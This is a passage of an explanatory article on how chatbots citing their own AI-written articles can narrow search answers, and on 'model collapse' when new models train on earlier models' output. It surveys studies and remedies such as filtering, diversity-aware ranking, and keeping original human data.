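Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which sells companies advice on becoming more visible in AI search. A finding that one article can change a chatbot's answer helps sell that advice, though the company has published its raw data.

The researchers ran 1,528 simulations with 1,019 questions. Most of the questions asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and the rest asked for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. In every round, a model answered the question ten times. The researchers count a comparison question as "collapsed" when all ten answers name the same things, and an advice question as collapsed when the two answers in every pair they check paraphrase each other. By this definition, which concerns only how alike the answers are, 79.6 percent of the simulations ended in collapse.

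The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 Chat, the version then used in ChatGPT, on 101 comparison questions and 57 advice questions.

| What happens to the AI articles each round | Rounds | Comparison questions collapsed, start and end | Advice questions collapsed, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| They replace all the sources | 10 | 3%, 88% | 30%, 91% |
| One article replaces one source | 20 | 3%, 88% | 21%, 95% |
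| One article joins a pool that the software searches | 30 | 2%, 77% | 32%, 75% |

Answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed on most questions when a new article replaced one source in each round. In one of the larger experiments, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22 to 89 percent. Answers stayed varied in a control test without the new articles.

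The final results depend on an unrealistic web where the only new pages are the model's. Even in the version with a search, a full run adds nearly 30 articles on one question to a pool that may have started with only five pages. The early rounds are harder to dismiss, because 23 percent of comparison questions had already collapsed after one article replaced one source, compared with 29 percent after articles replaced every source.

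The pages Graphite started from are evidence against a collapse today. A detector classified about 40 percent of the pages for the comparison questions as AI-written, but the answers to only about 3 percent of those questions had collapsed before the simulation added its own articles. Chatbots can evidently still give varied answers when much of the text they search is AI-written, at least while that text comes from many different prompts and models.

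### Why a model cites its own article

Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, the company's own account of the study, reports that the model cited an article based on its own answer 38.9 percent of the time. It cited other AI-written pages 9.4 percent of the time and human-written pages 7.4 percent. The model's articles answered the question more directly and were better organised, so the researchers adjusted for eight ratings of quality. After that adjustment, the citation rate was still about 26 percentage points higher for the model's own work, but AI authorship in general had no effect.

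Graphite suspects self-bias but can't tell whether the model favours its own style or its own conclusions. A simpler explanation may be that the article came from an answer that had drawn on all the other sources, so it can support more of the next answer than any one of them. Graphite has not yet tested whether one model also favours articles written by another.

Studies that hold the content constant find much less bias. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 paraphrased human passages that answered factual questions. When asked which passages suited the question, GPT-3.5 showed no significant preference for AI versions, though Llama 2 did. Neither model showed a general preference for its own text when writing answers, and accuracy mattered more than authorship. These are old models, but *On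 the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) similarly reports that AI rewriting of the sources did not affect the accuracy of answers when the versions kept equal amounts of the relevant material. These results suggest that Graphite's models cited their own articles more for their content than for their style. If so, a person who rewrote the same answer by hand could set off the same loop.

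Repetition makes this worse. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models give more weight to several paraphrases of one piece of evidence than to independent pieces. Five articles based on one chatbot answer could therefore outweigh reviews by five people who each tried the restaurants. This is the same double counting as in the lock-in model, but it happens within a single answer.

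Evidence from real search products is mixed. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, found that Google's AI Overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human ones, even after adjusting for search rank. *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, found practically no correlation (0.017) between how much of a page was written by AI and the page's position among the citations. Both findings can be right because how likely a page is to be cited is separate from where it appears among the citations.

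### Whether search engines rank AI text higher

A chatbot can cite only what its search finds, so a small bias in the ranking could matter more than the model's own bias. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 search systems on 14 collections that contained human passages and AI versions with the same meaning. The five systems trained on examples that people had marked as relevant favoured the AI versions on almost every collection. Results for the other eight were mixed, and some clearly favoured human text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that keyword search also varies in which kind of text it favours.

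The bias was usually modest. On five of the collections, the systems that favoured the AI versions gave them, on average, between 55 and 58 percent of the top five places, weighted by position, compared with 50 percent in an even split.

To find out whether the training caused the bias, the researchers trained three of the other systems on the same kind of examples. All three shifted towards AI text. On one collection, the share of weighted places that one system gave to human passages fell from about 64 percent to 51 percent. The researchers' explanation is that passages people mark as relevant tend to have more predictable wording than other passages, as AI text does, so the system learns to favour predictable wording as well as relevant content. This can only be part of the explanation, because predictability alone correlated very weakly with a passage's score.

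### What happens over repeated rounds

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions, then added one AI-written page to each set in each of 20 rounds. When AI pages made up half the pool, they filled 68 percent of the top ten results in a keyword search and 76 percent when a language model did the ranking. By the end, AI pages made up 67 percent of the pool and about 80 percent of the top results. The accuracy of the final answers hardly changed.

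Some of that advantage was justified, because the AI pages contained the correct answer more often than the originals (67 percent against 52). The researchers describe a severe loss of source diversity, but they measured who had written the sources, not how varied the claims were. They also made every AI page from the original human pages, never from an earlier answer, so the experiment tests only the ranking part of the loop. When they added deliberately false pages instead, the language model kept nearly all of them out of the top ten, while about a fifth of the keyword search's top results were false.

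Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested the full feedback loop in *Spiral of Silence*. Five models answered 800 factual questions, the researchers added the answers to the searchable collection, and the models answered again using the search results. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10 percent of the top 50 results. By then the researchers had added 50 AI texts about each question, enough to fill the top 50 by themselves, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

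More worryingly, the models' answers to individual questions stopped changing, even though their overall accuracy stayed level. For the questions they got wrong, documents with the correct answer sank in the rankings, and by the tenth round the top five results almost never contained it. Stable average accuracy can therefore hide the loss of the sources that would have corrected a mistake.

The loop may also make chatbots more alike. In *LLM Web Dynamics* (2025), several models drew on a shared collection and added their own output to it. A measure of the distance between the models fell from about 20 to about 5 over 60 steps. Checking one chatbot's answer against another's would then be less useful.

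### What this does to the gain from retrieval

RAG made answers more varied in the Copenhagen study, but it helped most on topics where the search results were already varied. If a search finds 20 pages that each give a different explanation of an event, their Hill-Shannon diversity is 20. If ten of those pages are replaced by articles that repeat one chatbot's explanation, the score falls to about 6, although the other ten pages are unchanged. Even a model that reproduced everything it retrieved would then give narrower answers.

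Topics with the least varied sources may be the most at risk of collapse. Graphite found that a question's answers were less likely to collapse if the first ones named more distinct things, though the correlation was modest (−0.34). If this holds for other kinds of question, the countries whose topics gained least from RAG could also be the first to lose that gain.

Estimates of how much AI-written text chatbots already cite vary widely. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four services and ran the cited pages through a detector. It flagged about 16 percent as AI-written, with a low of 7 percent for ChatGPT and a high of 28 percent for Microsoft's Copilot. The detector had missed about 31 percent of articles from sites known for AI content, so the true overall share could be nearer 23 percent. Graphite's figures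 for ChatGPT are much higher, at 39 percent in January 2026 and 43 percent in June. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Graphite mostly asked for the best of something, a common subject for marketers, and its January figure for advice questions was only 21 percent. The loop is therefore likely to affect shopping recommendations well before it affects answers about historical events such as the Soweto uprising.

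### Filtering, ranking and labelling the sources

A remedy has to change the top few search results to have much effect, and adding unusual sources further down the list would achieve little. ChatGPT consults 26 pages per question on average but cites only three, according to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026). It cites 44 percent of the pages it ranks first and 3.5 percent of those it ranks between 11th and 20th.

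The most obvious remedy is to remove AI-written pages. *Spiral of Silence* tested this with a detector, and on one of four sets of questions, more than 30 percent of the top five results were still human-written after ten rounds. Without the filter, human text had nearly vanished. But answers became less accurate on all four sets, by more than 14 percent on one, perhaps because the detector also removed good human pages. Detectors have improved since then, but Graphite points out that a single missed article can start a collapse.

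The same researchers also tried ranking for variety. Whenever the top five documents shared too many three-word sequences, the software dropped the most repetitive one and moved up the next result. Accuracy held steady or improved, but the filter preserved only a little human text. Neither method stopped the decline. Grouping claims by meaning, as the Copenhagen team did, might catch more repetition than comparing words, but it would take much more computation.

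Correcting the ranking software looks more promising. Huang and colleagues worked out how the embeddings of AI versions typically differ from those of human ones, and removed that component. The preference for AI text shrank in all five systems, to between 10 and 67 percent of its original size. This doesn't require retraining the software or judging whether a particular page is AI-written. It wouldn't help against an article that ranks highly because it answers the question well.

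Search companies can also choose sources by reputation. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that the sites AI Overviews cite are more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, and that nearly 30 percent of the cited sites don't appear on that page. Google is evidently already using something other than its usual ranking to select sources. Choosing by reputation protects accuracy more than variety, because credible sources can still all agree with one another.

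Provenance labels, which record where a page's content came from, have the least evidence behind them. Yu and colleagues propose tracing the content's origins before a page enters the search index, and flagging fluent pages that name few sources, but they tested neither idea. A label that only identified AI writing would miss an article by a journalist who asked ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then wrote the text unaided. To break the loop, the label would have to show that the list came from a chatbot, which the journalist may not want to disclose.

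Even with these remedies, it is hard to tell whether sources agree because they copied one another or because the matter is settled, since the search results can look the same either way. OpenAI told Axios it is "constantly refining" how it indexes and ranks pages but gave no details. Graphite's figures rose between January and June, which suggests that ChatGPT was not filtering out AI-written pages then.

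## Training new models on the output of old ones

In Graphite's simulations, a chatbot's answers narrowed even though the model itself didn't change. Model collapse is a slower process in which new models lose rare content and quality as they train on text that earlier models wrote.

### Why rare facts disappear first

A model learns from a limited set of texts, and any limited set will miss some rare facts. Suppose that a fact appears in 1 of every 1,000 texts, and that a developer trains a model on 1,000 texts chosen at random. The chance that any one text lacks the fact is 0.999, so the chance that all of them lack it is

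0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37 percent. Unless the model can work out the missing fact from something else, the fact won't appear in the texts it writes for its successor either.

A fact that survives one round of training can still be lost in the next. In a simple example, 1,000 different facts each have a frequency of 1 in 1,000. Each model reproduces the frequencies in its training set perfectly, and 1,000 of its texts become the next model's training set.

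| Rounds of training | Facts left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 632 |
| 2 | 469 |
| 5 | 268 |
| 10 | 158 |

As facts disappear, the remaining ones become more common and so harder to lose. Only one fact would be left after about 2,000 rounds.

A fact that appears in 1 of every 1,000 texts is less likely to be missing from a larger training set. With 10,000 texts, the chance of missing it is less than 1 in 20,000. But a larger set also contains rarer facts, and a fact expected to appear only once has a 37 percent chance of being missing, whatever the set's size.

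Real models don't reproduce frequencies perfectly. They may be too simple to represent the data, or the training method may have its own bias. These errors can add false material as well as remove true material. The settings that trim unlikely words from chatbots' answers also speed up the loss.

### The 2024 experiment in *Nature*

The standard reference is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They ran the experiment five times.

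In the best-known example, researchers prompted successive models with a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued with a muddled paragraph on church architecture. Generation 1's output mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, generation 5's listed languages, and generation 9's listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The researchers also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each next token when it predicts real text, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on generated text raised it again. The damage was minor when the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every round.

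Later generations of models increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, as would be expected if rare content were disappearing. But they also produced things the first model would never have produced, such as blue-tailed jackrabbits. The Copenhagen study's diversity score counts false claims too, so it could make a collapsing model look more varied than it is.

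The test conditions were harsh because generated text replaced all or most of the original text, and the software searched for the most likely continuations, which leaves out rare ones. The models were also tiny by today's standards.

### Adding to the old data or replacing it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that new data is usually added to old data instead of replacing it. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories, and each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the new stories replaced the previous ones. In the other, they were added to all the earlier stories, including the originals.

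Error rose from round to round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Accumulation also gave later models more text to learn from, so the researchers tried giving models the same amount of purely new text, and error still rose, though more slowly. Keeping the original stories therefore helped, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them.

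A simple mathematical model explains the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Say that the noise in the first batch of data adds an error of 1. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds another 1. If batches accumulate, the newest one is only 1/n of the data in round n, so its noise shifts the result by 1/n as much. The researchers measure squared error, so round n adds 1/n², and the total never exceeds

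1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645

| Data for each new model | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest batch | 10 | 100 |
| A growing amount, all from the newest model | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All batches so far, including the original | 1.55 | 1.63 |

*Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens this result by proving that, in linear regression, the probability of collapse is one when new data replaces old data and zero when data accumulates.

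A limit on average error doesn't guarantee that rare content survives. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces. When data accumulated, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

### Which experiment resembles real training

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, are more pessimistic about mixing real and synthetic (machine-generated) data. They found that even 1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In the simplest version of their equations, for a very large training set, the synthetic data adds an error of about

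p² × d

where p is the synthetic share of the data and d measures how much synthetic data differs from real data. Collecting more of the same mixture leaves p unchanged, so this error never goes away. At a share of 1 percent, though, it is only a ten-thousandth of d, compared with a hundredth at 10 percent and a quarter at 50 percent. A model trained on 1 percent synthetic data would stop improving only after its other errors had become very small.

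This is compatible with the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who count error as collapse only if it keeps growing. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, a model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and another called it evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

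Schaeffer and colleagues consider it highly unrealistic to assume that new data replaces all older data. Developers keep their old data and train on more each time. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Assuming that developers train on all the old and new data isn't quite realistic either, because they may use only a selection. In experiments with such selections, error seems to level off, but the researchers knew of no proof that it must.

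This criticism is convincing for the Nature experiment, but the share of synthetic data still matters. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes that developers have to choose the amount of synthetic data carefully even when they mix it with real data. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the safe share depends on the task. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) tested shares from 0 to 100 percent over seven generations of GPT-2 and reports that the damage nearly levels off when only part of the data is synthetic but keeps growing when all of it is.

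Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that collapse would be so slow that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. They calculated how long it would take to lose nearly all variety. In the example with 1,000 facts, that takes about 2,000 rounds, but 84 percent of the facts are gone after ten. The researchers expect some rare content to disappear from real models and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly, which matters more for knowledge collapse than when nearly all variety would be lost.

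### The claim that one data point is enough

Caswell (2026) wrote in *The internet is full of AI slop*, published in June on the technology site Tom's Guide, that tiny amounts of human data may keep AI from degrading itself. The underlying research, *Lost in Retraining* by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026. It applies to exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the Poisson distribution (which describes counts) but not large language models.

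In each round, the researchers fit a model to data that the previous model generated. With standard fitting and no outside data, the model eventually collapses. Adding a single real data point can prevent this, even with unlimited generated data, but the researchers must add a new one in every round. A model that avoids collapse may still be inaccurate.

Suppose a shop gets an average of 4 calls an hour, and a Poisson model has to estimate this number. Without outside data, its estimate eventually falls to zero and stays there. With one real hourly count per round, the estimate keeps returning towards 4, but the paper's formula implies a typical error of about 1.4 calls, which is no better than averaging two real counts. With 100 real counts per round, the typical error is about 0.14.

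The same is true of rare facts. If one of the 1,000 texts in each round came from the original collection, lost facts could return, but only about a dozen of the 1,000 facts would appear in the texts at any time.

King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) says that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but Jangjoo and colleagues write that the effect depends on the model and the data. They also caution that large neural networks work under very different conditions from the models they studied. The university mentions evidence of a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and says the team hopes to test larger ones.

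### Several different models instead of one

Using several models might also limit the loss of knowledge, if each retains something the others have lost. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested this with the same small Meta model and a version of GPT-2. The researchers divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model, so each copy trained on a different part. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally among them. They repeated the process for ten rounds.

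A single model trained on all the data did best for the first three rounds with Meta's model and the first two with GPT-2, then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average perplexity. Groups of sixteen started badly, because each model had only a sixteenth of the data, but improved over time. The best number of models grew with both the number of rounds and the size of the models. With a 350-million-parameter version of Meta's model, groups of sixteen did best over ten rounds.

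Hodel and West offer two reasons why using more models can help. A model learns little from text that resembles what it already produces, but it can still learn from text produced by a model with different training. Dividing the text among more models also gives each one less to train on, which helps once the text is so poor that more training does harm. Some of the benefit may therefore come from less exposure to bad data rather than from diversity, although their further tests suggest that the amount of data can't explain all of it.

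Replacing 10 percent of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most and narrowed the gap between the groups. The best number of models still rose with the number of rounds.

The experiment measures knowledge collapse only indirectly. Hodel and West define it as a decline to a narrow and inaccurate set of ideas, but they measured how well models predicted Wikipedia text. They also averaged the models' separate scores, which may underestimate what people could learn from all sixteen together.

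Today's chatbots probably offer less of this protection than one would expect from their number. The models in the experiment began with separate shares of the data, whereas large developers collect much of the same web data. Jiang and colleagues also found that answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar as repeated answers from one model. Hodel and West suggest monitoring how similar models are and subsidising specialised ones that use less common data.

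### How much of the web AI has written

All these results depend on how much AI text ends up in the training data. The web is a major source of that data. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest snapshot, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing.

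In early 2026, the share was 9.4 percent for .com addresses and 4.6 percent for .org, but only about 1 percent for .edu and .gov. A developer who favours university and government pages will therefore collect much less AI text.

Many of the pages in the sample are older than ChatGPT. Among those dated after its release, 35 percent showed signs of AI writing. This figure is less reliable for the whole web, because only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a date that software can read, and those pages may not be typical.

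The detector also makes mistakes. It flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people must have written. If it still wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written pages but catches all AI text, the true share in July 2026 was about 9 percent. If it also misses 31 percent of AI text, as another detector did in the study of cited sources by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the true share was about 13 percent.

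Pew Research Center compared the results with those of a second detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96 percent of pages, mostly ones that both classified as human-written. If the two flagged similar numbers of pages, the published statistics imply that each flagged only about six in ten of the pages the other did. The detectors are more reliable for tracking the overall trend than for judging a single page.

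*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) gives a much higher figure for August 2026, about one in four pages that crawlers can reach (22.9 to 24.4 percent). Like Pew's study, it uses Open Pangram, but it corrects for the detector's errors and adjusts the sample to represent all such pages. Detection errors alone probably can't explain the gap, because the detector would have to miss about 60 percent of AI text to turn Pew's 10 percent into 24. The choice and weighting of pages must matter too, so a range of 10 to 25 percent is more realistic than either figure alone.

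Most of the web is therefore still human-written, so it more closely resembles the experiments that added AI output to human data than those that replaced the human data. But the AI share is growing, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* finds that its growth is speeding up.

### Whether current models are getting worse

Leading models show no general decline. While the AI share of Pew's samples rose from about 1 percent to 10 percent, models became good enough to solve famous open problems in mathematics, and their answers became more varied in the Copenhagen study. A model can improve at mathematics while losing facts about minor poets, so rising capability is much better evidence against a general loss of quality than against a loss of rare facts.

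In Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*, Shumailov says that companies monitor their data closely for changes and would notice trouble early, so collapse is unlikely to affect their users. He thinks people who build smaller models are more at risk.

Filtering out AI text before training can limit the problem. If 24 percent of pages are AI-written, and a filter catches 80 percent of them while wrongly removing 1 percent of human pages, the AI share falls to about 6 percent. The benefit outweighs the loss on average, though the lost human pages could matter if they come mostly from people who write unusually.

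Many developers deliberately create synthetic text, however, often by having a model rewrite web pages more clearly. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to compare mixtures of synthetic and web text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training only on web text.

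The kind of synthetic text made a big difference. When a model wrote new textbook chapters instead of rewriting existing pages, training on those chapters alone gave notably worse results than training on web text. A rewritten page still contains information from its human author, whereas a new chapter depends more on what the model learned in training. Kang and colleagues describe their evidence on model collapse as mixed, and they tested only one round of training. They also measured average prediction error, which could fall even if rewriting removed a few details from each page.

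*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text. The French company PleIAs and its partners generated nearly 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a small amount of other material. When they repeatedly prompted one large model for questions about the articles, the wording became monotonous, so they trained a smaller model to vary the type, difficulty, language and style of the questions. A model with about 600 million parameters came within 0.7 points of a similar-sized Qwen model on open-ended tests and 4.7 points on multiple choice, though it was trained on only a small fraction as much text.

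The PleIAs models did much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which the researchers attribute to their limited set of sources. The articles they used make up less than 1 percent of the English Wikipedia. A developer can narrow what a model knows by choosing too few sources, even if the model works well and there is no second round of training.

Stored human text protects older knowledge well. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading developers already have large collections from before chatbots became common, which they can reuse for every new model. But those collections contain nothing about later events and discoveries. To cover those, developers need new human writing, which they have to find on a web where AI may already have written or edited a third of new pages.
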